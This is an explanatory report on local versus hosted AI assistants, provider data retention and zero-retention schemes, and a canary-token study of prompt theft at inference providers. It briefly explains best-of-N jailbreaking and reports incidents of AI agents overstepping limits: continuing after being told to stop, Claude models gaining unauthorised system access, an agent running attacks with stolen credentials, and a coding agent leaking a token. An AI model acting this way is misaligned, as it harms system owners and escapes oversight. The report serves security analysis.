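# Local and hosted AI assistants: should privacy and security controls depend on where the model runs?

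## The path of a prompt and the argument for relaxing controls

An AI assistant answers requests in ordinary language by running a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model can run on the user's own hardware or on a vendor's machines, which the user reaches over a network. Many organisations use this difference to decide how carefully staff must handle data. A hospital may let its doctors paste patient records into a model on its own server but forbid them to paste the same records into ChatGPT. Whether such a rule makes sense depends on which machines a request passes through and what each safeguard is meant to prevent.

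A prompt is the user's request plus any other text sent to the model with it. Inference means running a trained model on a prompt to produce an output. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Others keep them private, so users can reach the model only through the developer or a company it has licensed. Inference does not change the weights, so a patient's name in a prompt can end up in a later model only if someone stores the prompt and trains on it.

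Weight files vary enormously in size. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested four open models whose compressed files ran from about 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can store. University Hospital Bonn chose a far larger one, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and needed a server with eight data-centre graphics processors to run it, as Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, report. (A parameter is one of the numbers in the file.)

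### One letter, step by step

A hypothetical medical clinic in Lyon uses an assistant to summarise 400 patient letters a day (referrals, discharge notes and replies from specialists). This work is typical of generative AI in care. A draft guide from France's health authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL), *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), places drafting letters and summarising histories in the most common group of uses.

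When a secretary opens a letter and presses a button, the text goes first to the application, usually a web page with a server behind it. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Where should the AI actually run?*, describes planning a filter that would strip personal information before it reached the model. In the usual design, the text goes from the browser to the application server and then through the filter to the model, so the server receives the patient's name even though the model doesn't. If an outside firm runs the clinic's application server, the filter keeps the name from the company running the model but not from that firm. Moving the filter into the browser fixes this.

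The application then combines the letter with standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps a stored memory of past sessions, and often passages it has fetched from the patient's file because they look relevant (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The prompt that reaches the model can therefore contain much that the secretary never saw. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) warns that retrieved documents can end up in insecure logs or caches, and that a search component from another supplier may send the user's query to that supplier. The outside expert Barbera wrote the report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's own position.

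The next step is inference. The serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates the summary one token at a time. Even on a single laptop, this involves several programs. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the prompt as one component parses it, another rewrites it into the format the model expects, the inference engine holds it in memory, and the application around the engine may save it to disk. Each component has its own rules for copying and keeping the text.

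Some assistants can also use tools. The model's output then contains a request to search the web, query a database or send a message, and the application carries it out. The EDPB report describes a travel assistant that passes the user's preferences to a flight-booking system and the dates to a hotel system. A clinic assistant that checks drug interactions on an outside website would send that website at least the drugs' names.

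The summary comes back to the secretary, but copies stay behind. The company or department that runs the model may log prompts and outputs to find faults, and the application may keep a chat history. Backups copy the logs and the history, and can outlive the originals by months if nobody has planned for their deletion. The phrase "local model" describes only the inference step of this process.

### Where the model can run

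The available places form a series, and each step along it hands a little more of the machine to somebody else.

| Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | Who can get at the prompt during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop or phone | The user | The user, and other software on the device |
| The organisation's own server | The organisation | Its administrators, and any contractor with remote access |
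| Rented machine running open weights | The hosting company | The organisation, and the hosting company's operators |
| Cloud platform offering many developers' models | The cloud company | The cloud company, within its contract |
| The developer's own service | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer, and possibly its suppliers |
| Router | Whichever company the router picks | The router and that company |

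The user's software normally connects to a cloud platform, the developer's service or a router through an API (application programming interface), a network address that accepts prompts and returns outputs. A router forwards each prompt to one of many companies that run models, so the clinic's letters may go to different companies from one request to the next.

Slides that the CNIL (2024) presented to French universities rank a local system above a dedicated server, and a dedicated server above an API or consumer service. This ranking is a matter of degree, and other sources use the terms even more loosely. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) counts a model as local if it runs entirely within a company's own infrastructure or on end devices, but companies also call infrastructure "theirs" when they rent it. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports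 that "sovereign AI", the current business term for such control, can mean anything from owning the chips to running a downloaded model in a company's cloud environment.

Suppose the clinic downloads open weights and runs them on a server it rents in a data centre outside Lyon. It has chosen the model and holds the file, and nobody can change the model without its knowledge. No AI developer receives the letters, so none can train on them. Many people would call this setup local, but *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) points out that a hosting company's administrators with full ("root") privileges can inspect the machine's memory and extract prompts from it. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this, because ordinary inference needs the text in readable form. Confidential computing uses special hardware to try to keep a machine's operator from reading the data on it. A court can also send its order to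 the hosting company.

The rented server therefore belongs with the hosted models. Calling a model local supports conclusions about outside companies only if the model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation physically controls. Physical control is necessary but not sufficient. If an outside contractor has remote root access to a server in the clinic's basement, the contractor can read what the hosting company could have read.

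A clinic of this size could probably run a local model. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small open model that, after extra training on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts from radiology reports. Summarising mixed correspondence may be harder than that one narrow task. Speed is a smaller worry. Bonn's server produced about 25 tokens a second after a median wait of about three seconds. If each letter took a generous 1,000 tokens, including the working that such a model writes out before its answer, processing 400 letters one at a time would take just under five hours.

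Unlike a hospital, the clinic has little money to save by running its own model. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) estimates that a mid-sized hospital's 648,000 requests a day would cost $900,000 a year on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a server that could do the same work would cost $150,000 once (hardware only, without electricity or staff). The clinic's load is about one sixteen-hundredth of the hospital's. At the same price per request, it would pay roughly $550 a year for the hosted model, and although long letters might multiply that several times, it still wouldn't be a serious expense. A small clinic that buys its own machine is therefore paying for privacy, or for the freedom to drop some precautions, and the case for the purchase depends on whether it gets them.

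### Threats and the controls that answer them

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what that adversary can do. Without one, "more secure" has no definite meaning. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which splits the work between a user's device and a cloud, assumes a cloud provider that follows the agreed procedure but may be curious about what users write. It also assumes network attackers who can watch, replay or alter traffic but do not have the encryption keys. Ibrahim and colleagues, who study models on people's own machines, consider quite different adversaries: another program running under the same user account, a legitimate client of the same model server who wants to see other clients' conversations, and a supplier of a malicious weight file. They assume that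 the operating system is sound.

The curious provider, the main adversary in the cloud design, does not appear in the local study. Running the model locally removes that adversary but leaves the others. In Lyon, the controls need to protect the content of the letters and the fact that a named person is a patient. The adversaries include a hosted provider's staff, a burglar who steals the server, a receptionist curious about a neighbour, and the sender of a letter that hides instructions for the assistant (prompt injection).

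A control is a rule or technical measure that limits what may happen to data. These are the ones in dispute:

- Redaction removes names and other identifying details before the text goes further. It protects against everyone downstream of the filter and nobody upstream.
- Approved-tool lists tell staff which assistants they may use, and for what, which keeps data away from companies that the organisation has never checked.
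- Access limits settle who may open the assistant and which records it can fetch. They work against nosy insiders and stolen accounts.
- Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, on a disk or in transit. It stops thieves and eavesdroppers, though ordinarily not the operator of a machine while inference is under way.
- Logging records who asked for what, so that someone can find misuse afterwards. A log that includes full prompts is also one more copy of the letters.
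- Deletion sets a date after which prompts, outputs and histories go, and so caps what any later intruder or court order can reach.
- Sandboxing confines the assistant's software to the files and network addresses it needs.
- Human approval holds back an action, such as sending an email, until a person agrees to it.
- Vendor contracts bind an outside company on storage, reuse and subcontractors. The strictest storage term is zero data retention, a commitment to store nothing after processing, subject to stated exceptions.

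In the French draft guide, Renner and colleagues recommend many of these together. They call for a catalogue of approved uses, automatic logs that the clinic can consult even when the vendor hosts the system, and contracts that name every purpose for which a supplier may reuse data. They also restate the legal requirement that a third party storing health data from patient care on its servers must hold a special French certification.

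### The argument in four steps

People usually make the case for relaxing controls on local models in a sentence or two, but in full it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Organisations put extra controls on hosted assistants because a prompt reaches an outside company that may keep it, read it, lose it or have to disclose it.
2. With a local model, the prompt reaches no such company.
3. No remaining risk justifies those controls.
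4. So an organisation may relax them when the model is local.

Respectable sources accept large parts of this argument. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, state the first premise most strongly. They object that cloud providers can see everything clients ask, cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT, and recommend running models on networks with no outside connection. For the second premise, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that local inference "ensures data privacy because prompts never leave the device". *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* promises hospitals "absolute data privacy", which also implies the third premise.

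The clinic's own regulator, the CNIL, makes the most careful version of this argument in its *Q&A on the Use of Generative AI Systems*. It generally prefers on-premise deployment for personal data, and advises API users to keep such data out of their prompts as far as possible. Where the provider might reuse what staff type in, an organisation may have to forbid them to enter personal data. On premises, where the provider cannot reuse it, the CNIL calls such a ban "unnecessary". This relaxes only one control, the ban on entering personal data, and concerns only one threat, reuse by the provider. In the same document, the CNIL tells all deployers, wherever the model runs, to secure their data, train their users and carry out regular checks.

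The argument's form is sound enough, since a precaution that exists only because of some danger can be dropped when the danger is gone. But its premises don't hold for everything the argument covers. "Those controls" groups nine measures with different histories. The first premise is true of vendor contracts and of most bans on entering personal data. It is hardly true of access limits, since hospitals restricted who could open a patient's file because of their own staff, long before anyone had a language model. The second premise is true of inference on hardware the clinic controls, but it doesn't cover the search component, the tools or an application server that somebody else runs.

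The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the least defended. This premise covers every adversary except the provider. People who assert it tend to infer it from the second, as though a prompt that never leaves the machine must be safe there. Ibrahim and colleagues reject that inference. They treat local execution as one condition for keeping a prompt confidential, alongside how the system handles memory, stored histories and separate users.

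### The case for the same controls everywhere

The opposing view is that the same data needs the same controls wherever the model runs. A leaked psychiatric history does the patient the same harm whether it came from a data centre in Virginia or the clinic's back office. A uniform rule is also easy to teach, and no one has to know which machine runs the model. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) takes a similar view, calling for systems, "regardless of hosting", to fetch only the records they need, keep audit logs and have a clear way to pass doubtful cases to a person.

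Those three controls, however, address dangers that exist wherever the model runs, and the view fails when applied to the whole list. Without a vendor, there is no one to bind with a contract on data retention. Redaction can also remove useful information. Renner and colleagues note that the course of an illness can itself identify a patient with a rare disease, so a thorough filter would have to take out the history that the doctor wants summarised. That loss may be reasonable if it keeps the letter from an outside company, but it needs some other justification when no outside company is involved and the patient's own doctor reads the summary.

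Heavy controls can also push people to use personal AI tools instead. The hospital in Nancy counted 440,000 connections by its staff to personal generative AI tools in August 2025. The guide attributes this to how accessible the tools are, and gives no evidence that strict rules drove anyone to them. But a clinic whose approved assistant returns summaries full of blanks should expect some of its doctors to use a web-based assistant instead.

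Security engineers ordinarily fit controls to the threat. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of the US standards agency's project to adapt its general catalogue of controls to AI, lets organisations select and modify controls for the type of system and its "environment of operation". Where the model runs is part of that environment, alongside what the assistant can do and who can reach it.

Bonn is the nearest real case to the clinic, and its officials followed neither view. They approved the use of patient data without anonymisation on the local model, as the four-step argument predicts. But the data protection officer still required chats to disappear after at most 30 days, the information security officer wanted a live audit and documents on access control, and staff had to pass a course before they could log in. The engineers also blocked the model's servers from reaching the internet and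 set up monitoring that shuts the system down if a route out appears, which they could not have done in the same form with a hosted model. Nowak and colleagues write that "local deployment does not automatically equate to data security", because the hospital itself must protect the chat histories, prompts and server logs. The monitoring detected no breach during the pilot, but the pilot lasted one week and involved 22 radiologists, while the service now covers a hospital with more than 10,000 employees.

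## Retention: what hosted providers keep, and why

Bonn's data protection officer let the hospital keep chats with its local model for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps most prompts sent to its API for the same period, and Anthropic does the same with prompts to its most capable Claude models. Bonn's copies are on the hospital's own server, while a hosted provider's copies are held by a company that no patient chose. "We keep your data" can mean at least four things, and readers can infer little about the others from a promise about one.

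### Logs, stored features, training and human review

Providers use abuse-monitoring logs to look for fraud, hacking and other forbidden uses. Under OpenAI's *Your data*, its API terms as of late November 2026, these logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers (programs that label text, here as harmless or suspicious). OpenAI creates the logs by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

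Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or an uploaded file. OpenAI's API has many endpoints, each an address for one kind of job, and the terms set separate retention periods for each.

| What the clinic's application does | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a letter to the chat completions endpoint | 30 days | None, apart from caches |
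| Sends it to the responses endpoint | 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the programmer turns storage off |
| Keeps a running conversation on OpenAI's side | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Uploads the letter as a file | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Transcribes a doctor's dictation | None | None |

The programmer's choice of endpoint may therefore affect retention more than the contract does. Suppose the secretary in Lyon asks follow-up questions about a letter. If the application resends the letter to the chat completions endpoint with each question, OpenAI's copies expire after 30 days. If it uses the conversations endpoint, they stay until somebody deletes them, though the secretary sees no difference on the screen. With the assistants endpoint, the data stays on OpenAI's servers for another 30 days after the customer deletes it.

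Training use means that a provider uses a customer's text to train a later model. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. A provider can fully keep such a promise and still store customer text, such as a month of patient correspondence.

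The last meaning is human review, which patients would probably mind most. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable models, bars employees from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Such systems may flag medical letters by mistake, because a discharge note about a poisoning shares much of its vocabulary with the requests they look for.

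Companies can negotiate some retention terms. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers qualifying organisations a choice of retention periods, and Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* describes retention as configurable, with no training on customer data by default. People with personal accounts have fewer options. Anthropic already stores what they type into the Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* permits the company to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro tiers. Hospital staff in Nancy who turned to personal AI tools were therefore probably using the services with the weakest terms.

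### How many letters the provider holds

The size of the store that a thief, a dishonest employee or a court order could reach is a simple product:

records exposed = records sent per day × days kept

The clinic sends 400 letters a day, so after the first month a 30-day log holds 400 × 30 = 12,000 of them. If the application stores its conversations with the provider and nobody deletes them, the provider holds 400 × 365 = 146,000 letters after a year.

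Exceptions for flagged material add few records, but providers keep those records longer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one letter in a thousand and the provider holds flagged letters for a year (both numbers are invented). The provider would then hold about 146 flagged letters and roughly 12,000 others. Its reviewers are also most likely to open the flagged ones.

The formula covers only the letters in the store at one moment. An intruder who stays for 60 days can also collect the new letters that arrive each day, another 24,000, for a total of 36,000. Cutting retention to zero would remove the 12,000 old letters but leave the 24,000 new ones exposed, because the model has to process each letter to summarise it. Short retention therefore protects well against a brief break-in or a late court order, but gives little protection against someone who is already monitoring the system.

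### What zero data retention leaves out

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain their prompts or responses after processing a request. Under the API terms, a customer must first get OpenAI's approval. Zero data retention (ZDR) then keeps the customer's content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and stops applications from saving responses on the two main text endpoints, even if the programmer tries to turn that setting on. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps customer content out of the logs but lets applications save responses.

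This is narrower than the name suggests. OpenAI lists a number of exceptions, and the wording of the terms implies another:

- Many features are ineligible. Conversations, uploaded files, searchable document stores and fine-tuning jobs may keep application state even when the customer has ZDR. So may batches, in which a customer submits many requests together, so a clinic that sent its 400 letters as one overnight job would lose the protection.
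- Some copies are merely short-lived. To save work on repeated text, a cache may hold numbers that the model has computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours. A mode for slow requests writes the response to disk for about ten minutes.
- Outside tools follow their owners' rules. If the assistant sends a drug name to another company's server, that company's retention policy applies.
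- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier finds a suspect image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's settings, because US law obliges the company to report such material. A clinic that sends only text won't meet this exception. One that attaches clinical photographs of children might, if the classifier makes a mistake.
- The exclusion covers "customer content", which the terms distinguish from metadata such as classifier verdicts. On that wording, a note that a prompt looked suspicious could outlive the prompt.
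- OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. Where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may then keep, and let its staff read, the content that its classifiers flag.

A court can also order a provider to preserve what it would otherwise delete.

A careful customer can avoid most of these gaps. If the clinic sent plain text to the chat completions endpoint and used no tools, the provider would keep only a cache of at most a day's letters, and perhaps some verdicts. But the clinic would have to know which endpoint its application used, and the software firm could switch endpoints in a later update without any change to the contract.

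### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its best models. Its new model came in two versions: Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners only, and Claude Fable 5, for general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic designated both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused. From 9 June it kept all of these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Customers with existing ZDR agreements got no exemption, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned.

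The rule changed nothing for anyone else, because personal accounts already had retention and organisations with ZDR could keep it on earlier Claude models. However, customers can divide their accounts into workspaces with separate settings, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules out ZDR in any workspace from which users can reach a Covered Model. If one doctor at the clinic wanted Fable for research, and the administrator enabled it in the workspace that handled the letters, the letters would lose ZDR too. The clinic would need a second workspace for Fable to keep ZDR for the letters.

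Where the stored prompts were kept depended on how the customer bought access. Prompts from customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for many developers' models, stayed in Amazon's cloud, and those from customers of Google's equivalent platform stayed in Google's. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS also bought through Amazon, but Anthropic handled their retained data itself.

In its risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

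### Why a provider might need the records

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Keeping a record of earlier requests makes it possible to recognize all 500 as one person's repeated attempts, which a filter that checks each request separately can't do.

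That attack might take an hour, so keeping data for an hour could be enough to catch it. Keeping it for 30 days has to be justified by slower misuse, such as state espionage and data extortion, which Anthropic also cites. Channel Insider relays an example from OpenAI's side of the debate, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or a network administrator.

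Customers have their own reason to want monitoring, because their passwords and access keys can be stolen. If a criminal steals the clinic's API key, the criminal's requests arrive under the clinic's name. Under ZDR, the provider discards those requests along with the secretary's, so nobody there can later compare this month's traffic with last month's. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials.

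An attack may also come from the assistant itself. An agent, an assistant that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can do damage through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI gives the example of a system that carries on after its user tells it to stop. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

All this makes a good case for retaining some kind of memory, but a weaker one for letting the provider keep 30 days of full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the advisory firm Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report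 that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The example shows that the threat is real, but not how many such operations a 30-day store catches that request-by-request screening misses. A hospital would want to know that number before giving up ZDR.

### What regulated customers objected to

Many of the companies that complained accepted the security argument, at least by Anthropic's account of its talks with them, but they objected to Anthropic keeping the records. A bank that lets a new vendor store client data may have to notify every client, amend its contracts and audit the vendor's storage. Software companies that had promised their customers confidentiality had a similar problem, because a company those customers hadn't approved would now store their data.

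Customers found human review even harder to accept. Legal privilege, rules on inside information and drug-safety reporting all restrict who may read certain documents, and a reviewer at an AI company is not authorized under any of them. The customers already employed people with the training and clearance to review suspicious conversations, and they were willing to allow review if their own staff did it.

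The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it also faces a legal question. An abuse-monitoring log containing 12,000 letters looks very much like the stored health data for which French law requires a certified host.

### The providers' answers

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while, the company said, preserving zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the system with Anthropic's rule. Only a few early customers were testing it at the time, and OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

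Anthropic relented on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) together with Fable 5.1. Customers would be able to hold the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, and until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the announcement as promising "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That promise is overstated because, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* observed, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, whereas under ordinary ZDR nobody has to store anything.

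The temporary concession seems to weaken the safety argument, because if retention was essential in June, it is hard to see why some of the largest customers could do without it in the autumn. Even if Anthropic trusts these customers not to plan cyberattacks, a thief using a bank's stolen key would also be covered by the bank's ZDR, and stolen keys were one of Anthropic's reasons for retention. It seems more likely that Anthropic weighed a few months of extra risk against the loss of important customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

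Both systems have since moved past preview. OpenAI's API terms now list ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an available setting and cite the technical white paper. Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. According to Pogorelec, the beta covers Anthropic's own platform, both Amazon routes and Google's cloud, and will later extend to Microsoft's.

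The 30-day rule remains the default. It now covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic designated on 9 November, and non-enterprise subscribers cannot opt out. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option covers only the Fable models, and only in eligible customers' internal business applications. Anthropic can modify or withdraw it. A clinic that buys a finished product built on Claude can use the option only if the product's maker has agreed terms with Anthropic that extend it to the maker's customers.

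### Who holds the records, the keys and the alerts

The schemes differ in how they divide four jobs that an ordinary abuse-monitoring log leaves with the provider.

| | Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, on infrastructure it controls | OpenAI |
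| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer | Not specified in the API terms |
| Whose software reads it | The provider's | Anthropic's, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google's platform | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| Which people may read it | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | Nobody, unless the law requires it |

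Under EFS, the prompt goes to the model as usual, and the text of the exchange then moves to storage that the customer controls. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic and create an alert, called a "Safety Case", when they find a worrying pattern. The alert contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own records. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

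Customers turn on the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately, so a vendor who tells the clinic "we use EFS" may have adopted one part and left the others at their defaults. The clinic should ask which parts the vendor has turned on. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

OpenAI's version works in much the same way, but OpenAI is clearer about what it receives. When its software finds a risk, OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share content with OpenAI to support an appeal. In its announcement, Anthropic says the flags go to the customer but doesn't specify what Anthropic itself receives. This matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model. If criminals set up a front company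 and only that company received the alerts about its hacking, the monitoring would achieve nothing, so Anthropic presumably either gets some signal or relies on vetting customers beforehand.

Customer-held encryption keys also give only limited protection. Monitoring software has to read the records to find patterns in them, so the customer has to let the provider's software decrypt them. Holding the keys lets the customer cut off that access later, and it keeps out anyone who steals only the encrypted files. It does not hide the records from the provider's machines, which have already read them once to answer the requests.

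It is also unclear whether OpenAI can read content stored under its Private Retention setting. In August the company described an option that would store content under keys the customer controlled. It said its staff would have no copy of the keys and so could not read the content. But the API terms for Private Retention exclude human review "unless required by applicable law", and that exception makes sense only if OpenAI has some way to read the text. Either Private Retention differs from the option described in August, or that option also leaves OpenAI a way to read the content. The terms refer to an appendix of the white paper for details, and a hospital's lawyers should read that appendix before relying on the setting.

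Neither company's announcement gives the length of time its software examines. The Stack reports that EFS customers will store the data under their own retention policies. The announcement sets no minimum, though a customer who deleted everything after a day would presumably defeat the purpose. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which will determine how much work the customer's security team has to do. Neither announcement explains what stops a dishonest customer, or a thief with administrator rights over the customer's cloud account, from deleting records before the monitor checks them.

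Gogia considers the design feasible but hard to verify. A customer can inspect its own storage bucket but can't inspect the provider's machines to confirm that no second copy exists. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, might one day partly solve this problem. Until then, both schemes depend on trusting the provider, as ZDR always has.

They also leave the customer with something new to protect. Under plain ZDR, the provider didn't keep the clinic's letters, apart from the exceptions. Under EFS with a 30-day window, 12,000 of them would sit in a cloud account that the clinic had to configure, encrypt, audit and eventually empty. Gogia said that OpenAI's scheme moves the burden of keeping evidence without removing it, and the same is true of Anthropic's. A large bank has a department for this work, but for a clinic with a $550 annual bill,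 its own badly configured storage may be a greater danger than Anthropic's log.

The clinic may not need to choose, because the dispute concerns the most capable models and summarising letters probably doesn't require one. It could ask for ZDR on an earlier Claude model, in a workspace with no access to the Covered models, so that neither the clinic nor the provider keeps a 30-day store. It is less certain that a provider would approve so small a customer, since Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 organisations, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. If the provider refused, the clinic would still have 12,000 letters stored on somebody else's machines.

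## Leaks from hosted services: tests, breaches and traffic analysis

Customers can't inspect a provider's machines to check a promise of zero data retention (ZDR), but they can send prompts containing secrets that exist nowhere else and watch for anyone using them. The industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million such prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026, in a study led by its chief research officer, HD Moore. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

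### How the bait worked

A canary token is a fake secret planted so that any use of it reveals a leak. Moore's team planted web links, passwords, addresses of private code repositories and access keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys were genuine, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every action. Each secret went into only one request, so if somebody tried a key, the team could look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting used in that request.

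The team also mapped the routes that prompts took, and KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes its two methods. First, each request included a link to an image on Dragos's own server, so every system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Second, the team sent slightly broken requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

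A canary key in a prompt detects a thief only if the thief tries it, so the study's findings are a minimum estimate of theft. They are also better evidence about thieves who want cloud accounts than about thieves who want medical records. If somebody stole a discharge note from the clinic in Lyon, the theft would trigger no alert, because the note would contain no login details to try. The clinic could add an invented patient whose letter contains a unique link, but that would expose only a thief who opened the link.

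A canary also doesn't show whether anyone leaked the data deliberately. Suppose a key planted in a prompt to provider A is later used on a rented server. An intruder may have copied A's traffic, an employee may have sold A's logs, or A may have passed the request to a subcontractor with poor security. Dragos sees the same event in all three cases. *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰* (林, 2026) relays the researchers' warning that a provider whose logs are scraped by an intruder looks exactly like one that sells them. To tell these cases apart, investigators need other evidence, such as the timing of the leak or the provider's internal records.

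### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos concluded that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. The companies were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied these as well as the bait, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

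The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, which the team had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic at the point where it entered the provider's system. Within hours, in some cases, the attacker tested the keys, listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create user accounts that would keep working if the owner cancelled the stolen key. The keys were used to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker, working from a single rented server, used keys from two of the providers and so had probably broken into both.

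In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the provider's systems, so a provider can fully honour ZDR and still have prompts stolen.

Three hosting companies have published notices about incidents of their own, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises:

| Company | What happened | When |
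|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token into a public code repository. Somebody used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. | Mainly requests from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections, and could read requests during processing. | 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
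| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, where third parties may have read or stored them. | No dates given |

The dates at Together and Phala are close to those of the earliest and largest breaches Dragos found, but Dragos has not named the breached companies, so matching them is still a guess.

Storing nothing would have prevented the leak at Together, where the thief took saved samples. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. ZDR would have made no difference at Phala. If the clinic had sent its 400 letters a day to the affected model throughout those 18.2 days, the attacker could still have read about 7,300 of them (400 × 18.2). Running the model locally would have kept the letters away from both intruders.

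### Resellers who read the prompts

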